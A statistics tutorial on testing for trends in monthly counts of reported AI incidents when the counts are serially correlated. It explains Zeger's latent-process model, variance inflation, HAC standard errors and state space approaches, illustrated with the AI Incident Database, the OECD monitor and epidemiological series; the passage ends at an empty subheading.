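# Testing for trends in counts of reported AI incidents when the counts are serially correlated

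## Monthly incident counts and what a trend test assumes

An AI incident database is a public list of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or came close to doing so. Each entry has a date, so an analyst can count the entries by month, fit a line to the counts and test whether the line rises faster than chance would explain. The result is usually a growth rate and a p-value. The p-value depends on the assumption that, apart from the trend, a high count in March carries no information about the count in April, and there are good reasons to doubt this for AI incidents.

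### What the databases record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) draws on two general databases, as do other recent analyses. Human editors run the smaller one, the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone may submit a news story or public document, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. A report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing, that the editor attaches to an incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice becomes a second report on the same incident.

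Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the AIID held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, more than four reports per incident. For autonomous vehicles, they found 565 reports on 75 incidents. A monthly count of incidents comes closer to the number of separate events than a monthly count of reports, which mostly tracks how much journalists wrote.

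An incident is a unit of record-keeping, not of harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. In one, the chat platform Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Two others cover delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem how to decide when a single incident ends and whether a recurring failure should count once or many times.

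An analyst must also choose which date to use when assigning incidents to months. The incident date is when the event happened, the report date is when someone first published a report of it, and the entry date is when the database recorded it. These dates can be years apart. For example, one of the 148 incidents that entered the AIID in mid-2026 has an incident date of January 2020.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Language models then classify AI-related events as incidents if they caused harm, or as hazards if they could plausibly lead to harm. Events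 that fit neither category are excluded. A final step merges similar events.

AIM is far larger than the AIID. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026. The methodology page gives the daily intake as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure fits recent months, since the total was about 18,935 when the newest entry was from 10 November, which implies about 29 additions a day. Many of these are hazards in a loose sense. One entry for 5 December is a speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of catastrophic risks from AI. A monthly AIM total that includes hazards can therefore rise because public figures talk more about danger.

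### Three quantities in one count

Suppose a database shows twice as many incidents this year as last. AI systems may be doing more harm each time people use them. People may be using them more. Or journalists and editors may be catching a larger share of what goes wrong. Both Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues stress that a raw count mixes all of these, and the mixture is easiest to see as a product:

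expected count = harm rate × exposure × propensity to report

The number of reported incidents is the product of exposure, harm per use, and the share of incidents that get reported. Exposure means the amount of AI use in which an incident could occur, such as miles driven. On a logarithmic scale, growth in the count is the sum of growth in these three factors, so the count alone is not enough to work out how much each contributed. If use doubles in a year while harm per use falls by 10% and reporting stays level, reported incidents rise by 80% even though the systems have become safer.

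Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, told TIME in January 2026 that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. According to the AIM front page, incidents also appear to be getting more media attention, yet they have fallen as a share of all AI news. AI news is a poor measure of AI use, but the example shows that changing the denominator can reverse a trend. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

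A trend test checks only whether the expected count is changing, whatever the cause, and even that result can be wrong.

### Fitting a trend to counts

Ordinary straight-line regression suits counts badly, because counts cannot fall below zero and because busy months vary more than quiet ones. The usual alternative is Poisson regression. The Poisson distribution describes how many events fall in a period when they occur independently of one another at a given average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a month with an expected count of 20 has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. To add a trend, the analyst lets the mean change with time:

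log(mean) = a + b × month

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the slope. The expected count changes by a factor of e^b each month and e^(12b) each year, so the yearly growth rate is e^(12b) − 1.

Take an invented database with 480 incidents over 24 months, an average of 20 a month, and a fitted slope of 0.015. Twelve months give e^0.18 = 1.197, or growth of about 20% a year. Chance alone could have produced some slope even if nothing was changing, and the standard error measures how large such accidental slopes tend to be. For Poisson regression it is

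SE(b) = 1 / √( Σ μₜ (t − t̄)² )

where μₜ is the fitted mean in month t and t̄ is the average month, weighted by those means. A database with more incidents gives a smaller standard error. So does a longer series, since months far from the middle add most to the sum.

In the example, the standard error is 0.0066, so the z-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error, is 0.015 / 0.0066 = 2.27. The p-value is the probability of a z-statistic at least that far from zero, in either direction, if the true slope were zero and the rest of the model were correct. Here it is 0.023, below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so most analysts would call the trend statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for yearly growth is wide, from about 2% to 40%.

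Where a measure of exposure exists, the same model can absorb it. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues took the miles that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles and used them as an offset, a term that enters the equation with its coefficient fixed at one:

log(mean) = log(miles) + a + b × month

The slope then describes incidents per mile. An offset changes what the slope means, but it does nothing to make the months independent.

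The standard error formula assumes that months are independent when it adds up the information each one provides about the slope, as though none of that information overlapped. A standard error computed this way is called the naive standard error.

### Overdispersion and serial correlation

Real counts can break the Poisson model in two ways that analysts often run together.

Counts are overdispersed when their variance is larger than that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. This happens easily when events come in batches. Suppose incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20 a month and each incident brings exactly four reports. Monthly reports then have a mean of 80 and a variance of 320, four times the variance under a Poisson model. An analyst who fits a Poisson trend to the reports would get a standard error half as large as it should be.

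The two standard remedies are quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models. A quasi-Poisson model assumes that the variance is a constant multiple φ of the mean, estimates φ from the scatter around the fitted line, and multiplies the standard error by √φ. A negative binomial model uses a full probability distribution whose variance is the mean plus a multiple of the mean squared, so the extra variation is larger relative to the mean in busy months. In the 24-month example, a φ of 2 would raise the standard error to 0.0094 and lower the z-statistic to 1.60. The p-value would then be 0.11, and the 20% growth would no longer be significant.

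Serial correlation is the tendency of counts in nearby months to be high or low together after the analyst removes the trend. It depends on the order of the months, whereas overdispersion depends only on the size of the scatter. Suppose a 24-month series has twelve counts of 14 and twelve of 26. The counts could alternate every month, or they could stay at 14 for six months, then at 26 for six, and then repeat that pattern. Neither version grows steadily, and both have the same scatter because they contain the same numbers.

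| Order of the months | Estimated yearly growth | p-value, Poisson | p-value, quasi-Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 4% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Half-year runs | 25% | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Because the runs happen to start low and end high, the regression estimates growth of 25% a year. If the cycle began with a high half-year instead, the same test would find a significant decline of 20% a year. The quasi-Poisson correction helps a little, since the scatter is larger than Poisson, but the false trend remains significant. The correction can't account for serial correlation because φ is calculated from the sum of squared deviations from the fitted line, which doesn't depend on their order. A negative binomial model can't either, because it also multiplies together one probability per month as if the months were independent.

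Serial correlation limits what a negative binomial model can establish about AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues fitted one to deepfake incidents, using the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub to measure exposure and Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention. If attention comes in waves, the search variable may remove some of the serial correlation. The standard error ignores any correlation that remains and treats the counts as independent evidence.

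To handle the remaining dependence, an analyst needs a model of where it comes from. In 1981 the statistician David Cox divided such models into two classes, which *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* (2017) describes for counts. In a parameter-driven model, the dependence comes from a latent process, an unobserved quantity whose own random changes raise or lower the expected count from month to month. In an observation-driven model, the expected count depends directly on earlier observed counts.

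A parameter-driven model would fit a long spell of press interest in chatbots, which raises the expected count in several neighbouring months regardless of how many incidents each month yields. An observation-driven model would fit if one month's incidents prompt editors to search for similar ones the next month. A database may contain both kinds of dependence, and they can be hard to tell apart from the counts alone.

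Epidemiologists have worked with such series for decades, and their data resemble AI incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pathogens and AI systems both act on populations of unknown size, and that reporting is patchy for both. The practical question is how much dependence between months overstates the significance of a trend. It is a minor problem if a p-value of 0.03 should have been 0.06, but if it should have been 0.5, the trend may not exist.

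It is also unclear whether methods from disease surveillance carry over to incident counts. These methods include parameter-driven count models and the wider family of state space models, which use one equation to describe how a hidden state changes and another to describe how the data arise from it. They work best when the hidden state changes in a way the model can describe, as the level of infection in a population often does. But incident counts can jump because of how people search for incidents. In 2026, for example, Atherton came across manipulated videos from an election in Kosovo, worked backwards through the local press, and added a cluster of older incidents that the AIID had missed.

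## Why a shared hidden process makes a trend look too certain

A hidden process, such as a long spell of press interest, can push the counts of several neighbouring months in the same direction. *A Regression-Model for Time-Series of Counts* (Zeger, 1988) proposed the standard model for this to study trends in US polio. Statisticians later used the model to work out how wrong an ordinary trend test is when such a process is present.

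### Zeger's model

Let mₜ be the expected count that the trend line gives for month t. Zeger's model multiplies it by a latent factor eₜ:

count in month t ~ Poisson with mean mₜ × eₜ

The latent factor eₜ, which is not observed, has a mean of 1, a variance of s² and a correlation of r(h) between values h months apart. If eₜ is 1.3, the expected count for that month is 30% higher than the trend implies. Given the values of eₜ, the counts are independent Poisson draws, so any correlation between months must come from the latent factor.

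We can set the factor's mean to 1 without restricting the model, because if the factor averaged 1.2 instead, the intercept *a* would absorb the extra 20% and the slope *b* would stay the same.

The variance of a monthly count has two parts. For a given eₜ, the Poisson variance equals the mean, mₜeₜ, which averages out to mₜ. The mean itself also varies from month to month, and that adds mₜ²s². Together:

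variance = mₜ + s²mₜ²

Two different months have no covariance once the latent factor is fixed, so their covariance is simply that of their two means:

covariance of months t and t + h = mₜ × mₜ₊ₕ × s² × r(h)

The variance has the same form as in a negative binomial model, so a negative binomial regression allows for s². But it sets every r(h) to zero, which assumes that the latent factor's value each month is unrelated to its value in any other month.

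### What happens to the slope and to its standard error

Suppose an analyst ignores the hidden process and fits an ordinary Poisson trend. Davis, Dunsmuir and Wang (2000), in *On autocorrelation in a Poisson regression model*, derived how the resulting estimates behave in large samples. The slope estimate is still consistent, meaning it settles on the true value as the series gets longer. Poisson regression chooses *a* and *b* so that the deviations Yₜ − mₜ, where Yₜ is the count, sum to zero, and so do the deviations multiplied by t. At the true values of *a* and *b*, each deviation has a mean of zero whether or not the months are correlated, so both sums also have a mean of zero.

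In a model of counts on the log scale, a hidden process that multiplies the expected count becomes an additive term that only moves the intercept, so it does not bias the estimated trend. Dunsmuir and He (2016) showed in *Marginal Estimation of Parameter Driven Binomial Time Series Models* that this does not hold for binomial data, such as the share of each month's incidents that involve deepfakes. When a hidden process affects these shares, ordinary logistic regression gives biased coefficients however long the series is. In the simplest case, with a single explanatory variable, the bias is towards zero.

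The standard error is wrong even for counts. Let xₜ be the column of explanatory variables for month t: a 1 for the intercept, the month number, and any seasonal terms. The variance of the estimated coefficients is approximately

A⁻¹ + A⁻¹ C A⁻¹

where

A = Σₜ mₜ xₜxₜᵀ

C = Σₜ Σᵤ s² r(|t − u|) mₜmᵤ xₜxᵤᵀ

Statistical software reports the first term, A⁻¹, and the naive standard error is the square root of its entry for the slope. The second term is the variance that the latent process adds. C sums the covariances between every pair of months, t and u, including each month paired with itself. These same-month terms account for overdispersion.

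*Modeling Time Series of Count Data*, a doctoral thesis (Wang, 2002), sets out the proof and its conditions. The latent factor must be stationary, so its mean, variance and correlations can't change over time. Its values in months far enough apart must also be almost independent, and the correlations must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A stochastic trend breaks these conditions because it never returns to a fixed level, and a level shift that the model leaves out breaks them too.

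The explanatory variables must also be well behaved. Smooth trends and seasonal cycles qualify if time is measured as a fraction of the whole series. Wang explains why with the example of an expected count that shrinks by a fixed percentage every month forever. The counts eventually become all zeros, and further months can't improve the estimate.

These results hold for large samples, and convergence can be slow. Davis and Wu (2009), in *A negative binomial model for time series of counts*, extended the theorem to counts that are overdispersed even when the latent factor is fixed, and checked it by simulation. With 500 observations and a strongly correlated latent process, the formula gave a standard error of 0.555 for the trend, close to the 0.542 observed across simulated series. But the average trend estimate was 0.256 when the true value was 0.3, and it was still 0.292 with 1,000 observations.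 A monthly incident series has far fewer than 500 observations.

### The inflation for a slow trend

The matrix formula reduces to something an analyst can work out by hand if the expected count is roughly flat at m and the trend is a straight line. The error in the estimated slope is then approximately

Σ (t − t̄)(Yₜ − m) / ( m Σ (t − t̄)² )

The variance of the numerator depends on the covariance between each pair of months, weighted by how far the two months lie from the middle of the series. If the latent factor's autocorrelation fades quickly compared with the length of the series, any two noticeably correlated months lie nearly the same distance from the middle. Each month t then contributes about (t − t̄)² times the sum of its covariances with all months, including itself.

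That sum needs a specific form for r(h). The usual choice is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each month keeps a fraction f of the previous month's deviation from 1 and adds a new random shock. The correlation between months h apart is then f^h, and the sum is

m + m²s²(1 + 2f + 2f² + 2f³ + …) = m + m²s²(1 + f)/(1 − f)

A Poisson model has only the first m. Dividing by it gives the variance inflation factor:

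inflation = 1 + m s² (1 + f)/(1 − f)

The inflation grows with the number of incidents per month, the size of the latent swings, and their persistence. The persistence term is 1 when f is 0, 5.7 when f is 0.7, and 19 when f is 0.9.

Suppose a database has m = 30 incidents a month, with s² = 0.1 and f = 0.7. The latent factor then typically moves the expected count about a third above or below the trend, and about half of any deviation remains after two months. Since m s² = 3, the variance is inflated by a factor of 1 + 3 × 5.67 = 18. The true standard error is therefore √18, or about 4.2, times the one that Poisson regression gives. When there is no trend, the z-statistic exceeds 1.96 in absolute value in 64% of series instead of the intended 5%.

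A quasi-Poisson model estimates the overdispersion as 1 + m s² = 4, so it doubles the Poisson standard error. The standard error is still too small by a factor of 2.1, and the test finds a trend 36% of the time when there is none.

With an average of 0.6 incidents a month and the same latent factor, the problem nearly disappears:

| | 30 incidents a month | 0.6 incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| Overdispersion, 1 + m s² | 4 | 1.06 |
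| Variance inflation factor | 18 | 1.34 |
| True standard error ÷ Poisson standard error | 4.2 | 1.16 |
| False-positive rate, Poisson | 64% | 9% |
| False-positive rate, quasi-Poisson | 36% | 8% |
| Correlation between neighbouring months, latent factor | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correlation between neighbouring months, counts | 0.53 | 0.04 |

The smaller figure is realistic for a narrow category. The 75 autonomous vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues found would average about 0.6 a month if spread over ten years. When incidents are that rare, the randomness of individual events outweighs the effect of a latent factor that varies modestly. A latent factor that varies widely still matters. With s² = 2, the inflation at 0.6 incidents a month is nearly 8.

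The formula assumes a long series, so it somewhat overstates the inflation in a short one. Adding up the covariances gives 15.7 for 60 months and 12.5 for 24 months, instead of 18. Even with 24 months, the Poisson test has a false-positive rate of 58%.

The same calculation further weakens the evidence for growth in the invented 24-month database from the previous section. There, an overdispersion of 2 raised the p-value for growth of 20% a year from 0.023 to 0.11. At 20 incidents a month, that overdispersion corresponds to s² = 0.05. If the latent factor also has f = 0.7, the inflation over 24 months is 4.8 and the p-value rises to 0.30. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a decline of 15% a year to growth of 68% a year.

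#### Why a bigger database does not solve the problem

Multiplying the inflation by the naive variance gives the true variance of the slope:

( 1/m + s²(1 + f)/(1 − f) ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Only the first term in the brackets shrinks as the database collects more incidents per month. The second stays the same, because all the incidents in a month share one value of the latent factor. If the database in the main example grew from 30 incidents a month to 300, the naive standard error would fall by a factor of 3.2, but the true one would fall by less than 3%. Adding more months does reduce the true standard error, because each month adds a new value of the latent factor and makes the sum in the denominator larger.

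This matters most for AIM, which was adding roughly 870 incidents and hazards a month in late 2026. Suppose f is again 0.7 and news coverage moves that total up or down by only about 10%, so that s² is 0.01. The inflation is then about 50, and a Poisson test would find a trend in 78% of trendless series. These values of s² and f are illustrative, but with so many entries, even small shared swings can make a naive test unreliable.

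### Why a quiet correlogram is weak reassurance

Analysts usually check for serial correlation by plotting a correlogram, which shows how strongly the residuals (the deviations from the fitted trend) correlate at each lag. Zeger's model shows why the naive standard error may be too small even when the bars stay within the band expected from independent data.

For a flat trend, dividing the covariance of two months by their variance gives

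correlation of counts = r(h) × m s² / (1 + m s²)

The fraction on the right is always less than 1 because the counts include Poisson noise, which is independent from month to month. The counts are therefore always less correlated than the latent factor behind them. With 30 incidents a month, a latent correlation of 0.7 produces a correlation of 0.53 in the counts, which a few years of data would usually be enough to detect. With 0.6 incidents a month, it produces a correlation of 0.04. The usual 95% band is about ±2/√n for n months, so a correlation of 0.04 would reach the edge of the band only after about two centuries of monthly data.

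Wang found a case like this in daily asthma visits to a hospital near Sydney between 1990 and 1993. The latent factor had an estimated correlation of 0.76 from one day to the next, but the residuals had a correlation of 0.017. Wang called the residual correlations "completely misleading".

In the example with 0.6 incidents a month, the hidden correlation does little harm because the variance inflation is also small. Hidden correlation is more dangerous when the latent factor is weak but persistent. With ten years of monthly data, 5 incidents a month, s² = 0.025 and f = 0.9, the correlation between neighbouring counts is only 0.1, well within the band of ±0.18, and the overdispersion is 1.125. Most analysts would see nothing wrong. But the correlations at longer lags are 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and so on. Each is too small to notice, but together they inflate the variance of the slope by a factor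 of 2.8. A Poisson test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would then find a false trend 24% of the time.

An analyst who noticed the correlation of 0.1 might still correct too little. If the counts themselves followed an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.1, serial correlation would raise the variance by only 22% beyond the effect of overdispersion. Here it raises the variance by about 150%, because the correlations start small but fade slowly.

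Formal tests share this weakness. Wang simulated series of 100 observations in which the log of the latent factor had a variance of 1, ten times that of the main example here, and a correlation of 0.4 between neighbours. Six tests for serial correlation detected it in only 31% to 39% of the series. Persistence can also make the latent factor itself harder to detect. With a small latent variance of 0.05 and a straight-line trend, the best test for extra variation found the factor 44% of the time when the latent values were independent, but only 23% of the time when they were strongly correlated. This is probably because the fitted trend absorbs part of a slow swing, which leaves less of it in the residuals.

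Large bars in a correlogram are good evidence that the naive standard error is too small, but their absence is only weak evidence that the standard error is adequate unless the series is long and the counts are high.

### When the usual corrections overstate the uncertainty

Dependence between months affects the coefficient of a trend more than the coefficient of a variable that changes quickly. A latent factor that rises slowly raises the March and April counts by about the same amount, so it can look like a trend but has little effect on the difference between the two months. The coefficient of a quickly changing variable depends on such differences.

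For a seasonal cycle, the persistence term in the inflation formula becomes

(1 − f²) / (1 − 2f cos ω + f²)

where ω is 2π divided by the length of the cycle in months. In the main example, with 30 incidents a month, the inflation is 18 for the trend, 6.5 for a yearly cycle, 2.9 for a half-yearly cycle, and 1.5 for a variable that alternates every month. A quasi-Poisson model multiplies all of these variances by 4. It corrects too little for the trend and the yearly cycle, and too much for the other two.

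Weekly measles cases in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia show the same pattern. In *Generalised Linear Models Driven by Latent Processes*, Barreto-Souza and Chan (2026) fitted a trend and three seasonal cycles to 646 weeks of data from 2001 to 2013, and compared the naive standard errors with ones that allow for a persistent latent process.

| Term | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error | Ratio |
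|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.057 | 0.981 | 17 |
| 52-week cycle (cosine) | 0.027 | 0.216 | 8 |
| 26-week cycle (cosine) | 0.023 | 0.148 | 6 |
| 13-week cycle (cosine) | 0.019 | 0.097 | 5 |

The correction multiplies the variance of the trend by almost 300. The decline in measles was steep enough that it remains significant, although its z-statistic falls from 59 to 3.4. The two shorter cycles are not significant after the correction.

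In the Sydney asthma data, the standard errors for Sundays and Mondays rose only from 0.051 to 0.055 when Wang allowed for the latent process. Wang averaged humidity over a week, so it changes more slowly, and its standard error rose from about 0.048 to 0.066.

Negative correlation between successive months reduces the variance of the estimated trend. It might arise if editors clear a backlog one month and have little left to enter the next. With 30 incidents a month, s² = 0.1 and f = −0.5, the trend's variance is twice its Poisson value, but a quasi-Poisson model multiplies the Poisson value by 4. The model's false-positive rate is therefore about 0.6% instead of 5%, so it will miss real trends.

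The matrix C is a covariance matrix, so the second term of the variance formula can't be negative. If Zeger's model holds, an ordinary Poisson regression can therefore understate the uncertainty of a trend but never overstate it. Real databases may not fit the model. For example, if editors added about 25 incidents every month because they had no time for more, the counts would vary less than a Poisson distribution predicts. No latent factor can produce that, and Poisson standard errors would then be too large.

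### Beyond Poisson counts

*Inference in Generalized Linear Models for Time Series of Counts*, by Blais, MacGibbon and Roy, extended Zeger's results from Poisson counts to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Poisson and binomial distributions. Davis and Wu proved a similar theorem for ordinary regression estimates that ignore the latent process. Their theorem places restrictions on the link function, which connects the mean to the explanatory variables.

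Barreto-Souza and Chan relaxed those restrictions in 2026. In their model the latent factor always multiplies the mean, as it does in Zeger's, but the data may also follow a distribution with a separate dispersion parameter that the analyst estimates. One such distribution is the gamma, which suits positive quantities that aren't counts, such as the financial losses from each month's incidents. The variance formula again has an ordinary part and a part from the latent process.

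They applied the gamma version to the thickness of 634 yearly layers of glacial sediment in Massachusetts. The trend coefficient was −0.016 with a naive standard error of 0.003, which made the trend highly significant. Allowing for the hidden process raised the standard error to 0.012, and the trend was no longer significant.

The size of the correction depends on the latent process the analyst assumes. For the measles trend, Barreto-Souza and Chan obtained a standard error of 0.981 with a log-normal process and 0.946 with a gamma process, both highly persistent. They obtained 0.604 with a third process, whose estimated week-to-week correlation was only 0.33.

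The analyst must also estimate s² and the correlations from the same counts, and errors in those estimates carry over into the standard error. *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* tested this with simulated series of 1,000 observations that contained a trend and a strongly correlated latent process. When the latent process switched between two levels, the formula of Davis and colleagues gave an average standard error of 0.034, half the true value of 0.068. Even a corrected test can therefore make a trend look too certain.

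## Methods that allow for serial correlation

The simplest way to allow for a latent process is to keep the Poisson estimate of the slope and replace only its standard error. Other methods use the correlation to re-estimate the slope, or fit a full probability model of the latent process. Observation-driven models do not include a latent process. These methods differ in how hard they are to use and in what their trend coefficients mean.

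### Keeping the estimate and correcting its standard error

Since the Poisson slope is consistent even with a latent process, an analyst can leave it alone. The correction has four steps:

1. Fit the ordinary Poisson trend and save the fitted means μ̂ₜ and the residuals Yₜ − μ̂ₜ.
2. Test whether the residuals vary more than Poisson counts would.
3. Estimate the latent variance s² and the latent correlations from the residuals.
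4. Put these estimates into the matrix formula A⁻¹ + A⁻¹CA⁻¹ and take the square root of the slope's entry.

#### Testing for a latent process

For a Poisson count, the squared residual and the count itself have the same average, μₜ. A latent process adds s²μₜ² to the squared residual and nothing to the average count. The standard test therefore adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation:

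S = Σ [ (Yₜ − μ̂ₜ)² − Yₜ ] / √( 2 Σ μ̂ₜ² )

If there is no latent process, S approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and large positive values are evidence of a latent process. Residuals from a fitted line are slightly too small because the line was fitted to the same data. Dean and Lawless proposed a version of the test that corrects for this by adding a small amount back for each month, and Wang preferred it after comparing four such tests. At a nominal 5% level, it wrongly rejected the hypothesis of no latent process in 5.8% of simulated series of 100 observations with a trend and no latent process.

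S measures extra variation, not correlation, so a significant result doesn't show that neighbouring months move together, and an insignificant result doesn't rule it out. In the earlier example of a weak but persistent latent factor, with 5 incidents a month, S averages about 1 but must exceed 1.64 to be significant. The test will therefore usually miss that factor, even though it inflates the variance of the slope by a factor of 2.8. Correcting the standard error is safer, whatever the test result.

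#### Estimating the latent variance and correlations

The usual estimates come from matching averages. Since (Yₜ − μₜ)² − μₜ has an average of s²μₜ², Zeger estimated the latent variance as

ŝ² = Σ [ (Yₜ − μ̂ₜ)² − μ̂ₜ ] / Σ μ̂ₜ²

For the covariance between months h apart, the analyst multiplies residuals that are h months apart and divides by the matching products of means:

ĉ(h) = Σ (Yₜ − μ̂ₜ)(Yₜ₋ₕ − μ̂ₜ₋ₕ) / Σ μ̂ₜμ̂ₜ₋ₕ

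Nothing needs subtracting here, because Poisson noise in one month is independent of Poisson noise in another.

Brännäs and Johansson weighted the months differently from Zeger, and Wang worked out the weights that would be best if the latent values were independent. In monthly US polio counts, the best weights reduced the approximate variance of ŝ² by only about 13% compared with Zeger's version. All of these formulas can give a negative variance estimate or a correlation estimate above 1.

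The larger problem is that the estimates are biased downward, because the fitted trend absorbs part of any slow swing. In the main example from the previous section, observed for 24 months, Zeger's estimate of s² averages about 0.06 instead of 0.1, and the estimated correlation between neighbouring months is about 0.5 instead of 0.7. Those values imply a variance inflation of about 5.5 instead of 12.5. The corrected standard error is far better than the naive one but still a third too small.

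Davis and colleagues called the bias in the earlier estimators severe and derived adjustments for it. Wang found that the estimated correlations are less biased than the estimated covariances, because most of the bias comes from ŝ². To correct the bias, an analyst can start with trial values of s² and f, calculate how far the residual-based estimates should fall short on average, add the shortfall back, and repeat until the values stop changing.

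Simulation can replace the large-sample formula in the last step. Barreto-Souza and Chan used a parametric bootstrap, in which they generated 1,000 artificial measles series from their fitted model, refitted the Poisson regression to each, and took the spread of the estimates as the standard error. For the measles trend with a log-normal latent process, the bootstrap standard error was 0.879, compared with 0.981 from the formula. Any error in the estimated latent process also affects the bootstrap standard error, because the artificial series have only as much persistence as the fitted model specifies.

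#### Standard errors that need no model of the latent process

Heteroskedasticity-and-autocorrelation-consistent (HAC) standard errors skip the estimation of s² and f. For each month, the analyst multiplies the residual by the explanatory variables to get gₜ = xₜ(Yₜ − μ̂ₜ). The products of these terms then estimate the covariances directly:

Ĉ = Σₜ gₜgₜᵀ + Σₕ Σₜ ( gₜgₜ₋ₕᵀ + gₜ₋ₕgₜᵀ ), for lags h = 1 to ℓ

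The variance of the coefficients is A⁻¹ĈA⁻¹. There is no separate Poisson term, because the same-month products already contain the Poisson noise.

The analyst has to choose ℓ, the longest lag to include. Including every lag gives a variance of exactly zero, because the fitted Poisson regression coefficients make the gₜ sum to zero. *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* follows a rule from the econometrician Halbert White that ℓ should be less than the cube root of the number of observations. With 60 months of data, ℓ can be at most 3.

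Three lags are enough only if the correlation fades quickly. In the main example, with f = 0.7, the variance inflation is about 18 and three lags capture about 13 of it, which makes the standard error 14% too small. With f = 0.9, they capture 19 out of 58, and the standard error is 43% too small. These figures don't include the bias from using residuals, which makes the standard error even smaller.

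The same paper compared HAC errors with the formula of Davis and colleagues in simulated series of 1,000 observations with a trend. When the latent process was a continuous autoregression, the true standard error was 0.040. The HAC method gave 0.033 on average and the formula gave 0.019. HAC errors are a sensible minimum because they are easy to compute and need no assumption about the shape of the latent process, but they are still too small for a trend in a short series.

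### Re-estimating the slope with Zeger's equations

Poisson regression weights months as if one with many incidents were much more informative than one with few. This is not true when the counts depend on a latent process, because all the incidents in a month share one latent value. Zeger's method adjusts the weights to account for this.

In matrix form, Poisson regression solves

Dᵀ A⁻¹ (Y − μ) = 0

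where Y − μ is the column of deviations, D contains the derivatives of the means with respect to the coefficients, and A is now the diagonal matrix of the means. Zeger replaced A by the full covariance matrix of the counts. Heinen (2003), in *Modelling Time Series Count Data*, writes it as

V = A + s² A R A

where R holds the latent correlations.

Solving the equations requires s² and R, which are estimated from residuals that themselves depend on the coefficients. Starting from the ordinary Poisson fit, the analyst therefore estimates s² and the correlations as above, builds V, and solves for new coefficients, repeating these steps until the coefficients converge. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of (DᵀV⁻¹D)⁻¹.

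In 1988 inverting V was slow for a long series, so Zeger used an approximation. It weights each deviation by dividing it by its standard deviation, then filters it by subtracting the part that earlier deviations predict. Ordinary least squares can handle what remains. Heinen compares this to the Cochrane–Orcutt method, a long-established way to fit a regression line when the errors are autocorrelated. A modern computer can invert V instantly for a monthly series.

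The new weights matter most when a database has grown a lot. Suppose the expected count rises from 30 a month to 120, and s² is 0.1. Poisson regression gives a month at the end four times the weight of a month at the start. Leaving correlation aside, the information in a month is μ/(1 + s²μ), which is 7.5 for the early month and 9.2 for the late one. Zeger's equations therefore give the late month only 1.2 times the weight, so an unusual spell near the end of the series has less influence on the slope than it would in Poisson regression.

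Reweighting the counts to account for serial correlation helps little when the expected count is roughly flat. Kong and Lund (2023) note in *Poisson Count Time Series* that it hardly improves on a plain average for estimating a constant level from a long series. Davis and Wu make a similar comparison with linear regression, where ordinary least squares usually does as well as maximum likelihood in large samples.

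Zeger's method needs only the means, variances and correlations of the latent process, not its full distribution. But because it has no likelihood, the analyst can't use likelihood-based tests to compare models. It also relies on the same biased estimates of s² and f, and if these are too small, the standard errors will be too.

### Fitting a state space model by full likelihood

A state space model completes the description by giving the hidden process a probability distribution. Franco, Migon and Prates, in *A Monte Carlo study and data analysis for time series of counts*, set out the usual version, which for a linear trend is

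observation equation: Yₜ ~ Poisson( exp(a + b·t + Zₜ) )

state equation: Zₜ = f·Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ, with uₜ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Zₜ is the logarithm of Zeger's latent factor. It follows an AR(1) process with variance σ²/(1 − f²).

If the analyst could see every Zₜ, the probability of the data would be a simple product. Since they are hidden, the likelihood has to average over every path that Z could have taken:

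L = ∫ … ∫ Πₜ p(Yₜ | Zₜ) p(Zₜ | Zₜ₋₁) dZ₁ … dZₙ

With 60 months of counts, the likelihood is a 60-fold integral. If f were zero, it would split into 60 easy one-dimensional integrals. It doesn't split when f is above zero, because each Zₜ shares one term with the previous month's Z and another with the next month's. Trying 20 values of Z for each month would mean summing over about 10⁷⁸ paths. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that updates the estimate of the hidden state one observation at a time, would give the likelihood exactly if the counts were normally distributed, but here they are Poisson.

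A hidden Markov model avoids the integral by allowing only a few latent levels, such as "quiet" and "busy". The analyst carries forward the probability of each level from one month to the next, and the likelihood becomes a product of small matrices. The same method can work for a single continuous state approximated on a fine grid, but it requires much more computation when the model has several such states.

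*Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* found that a two-level model was worth using only when the levels were far apart. In the most extreme cases, the model's estimate had 55% of the variance of the ordinary Poisson estimate. But when the regression had many explanatory variables, the model's reported standard error could be as little as half the true one. The paper therefore recommends the ordinary Poisson estimate in most cases, including when the latent process varies continuously.

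#### Four ways to handle the integral

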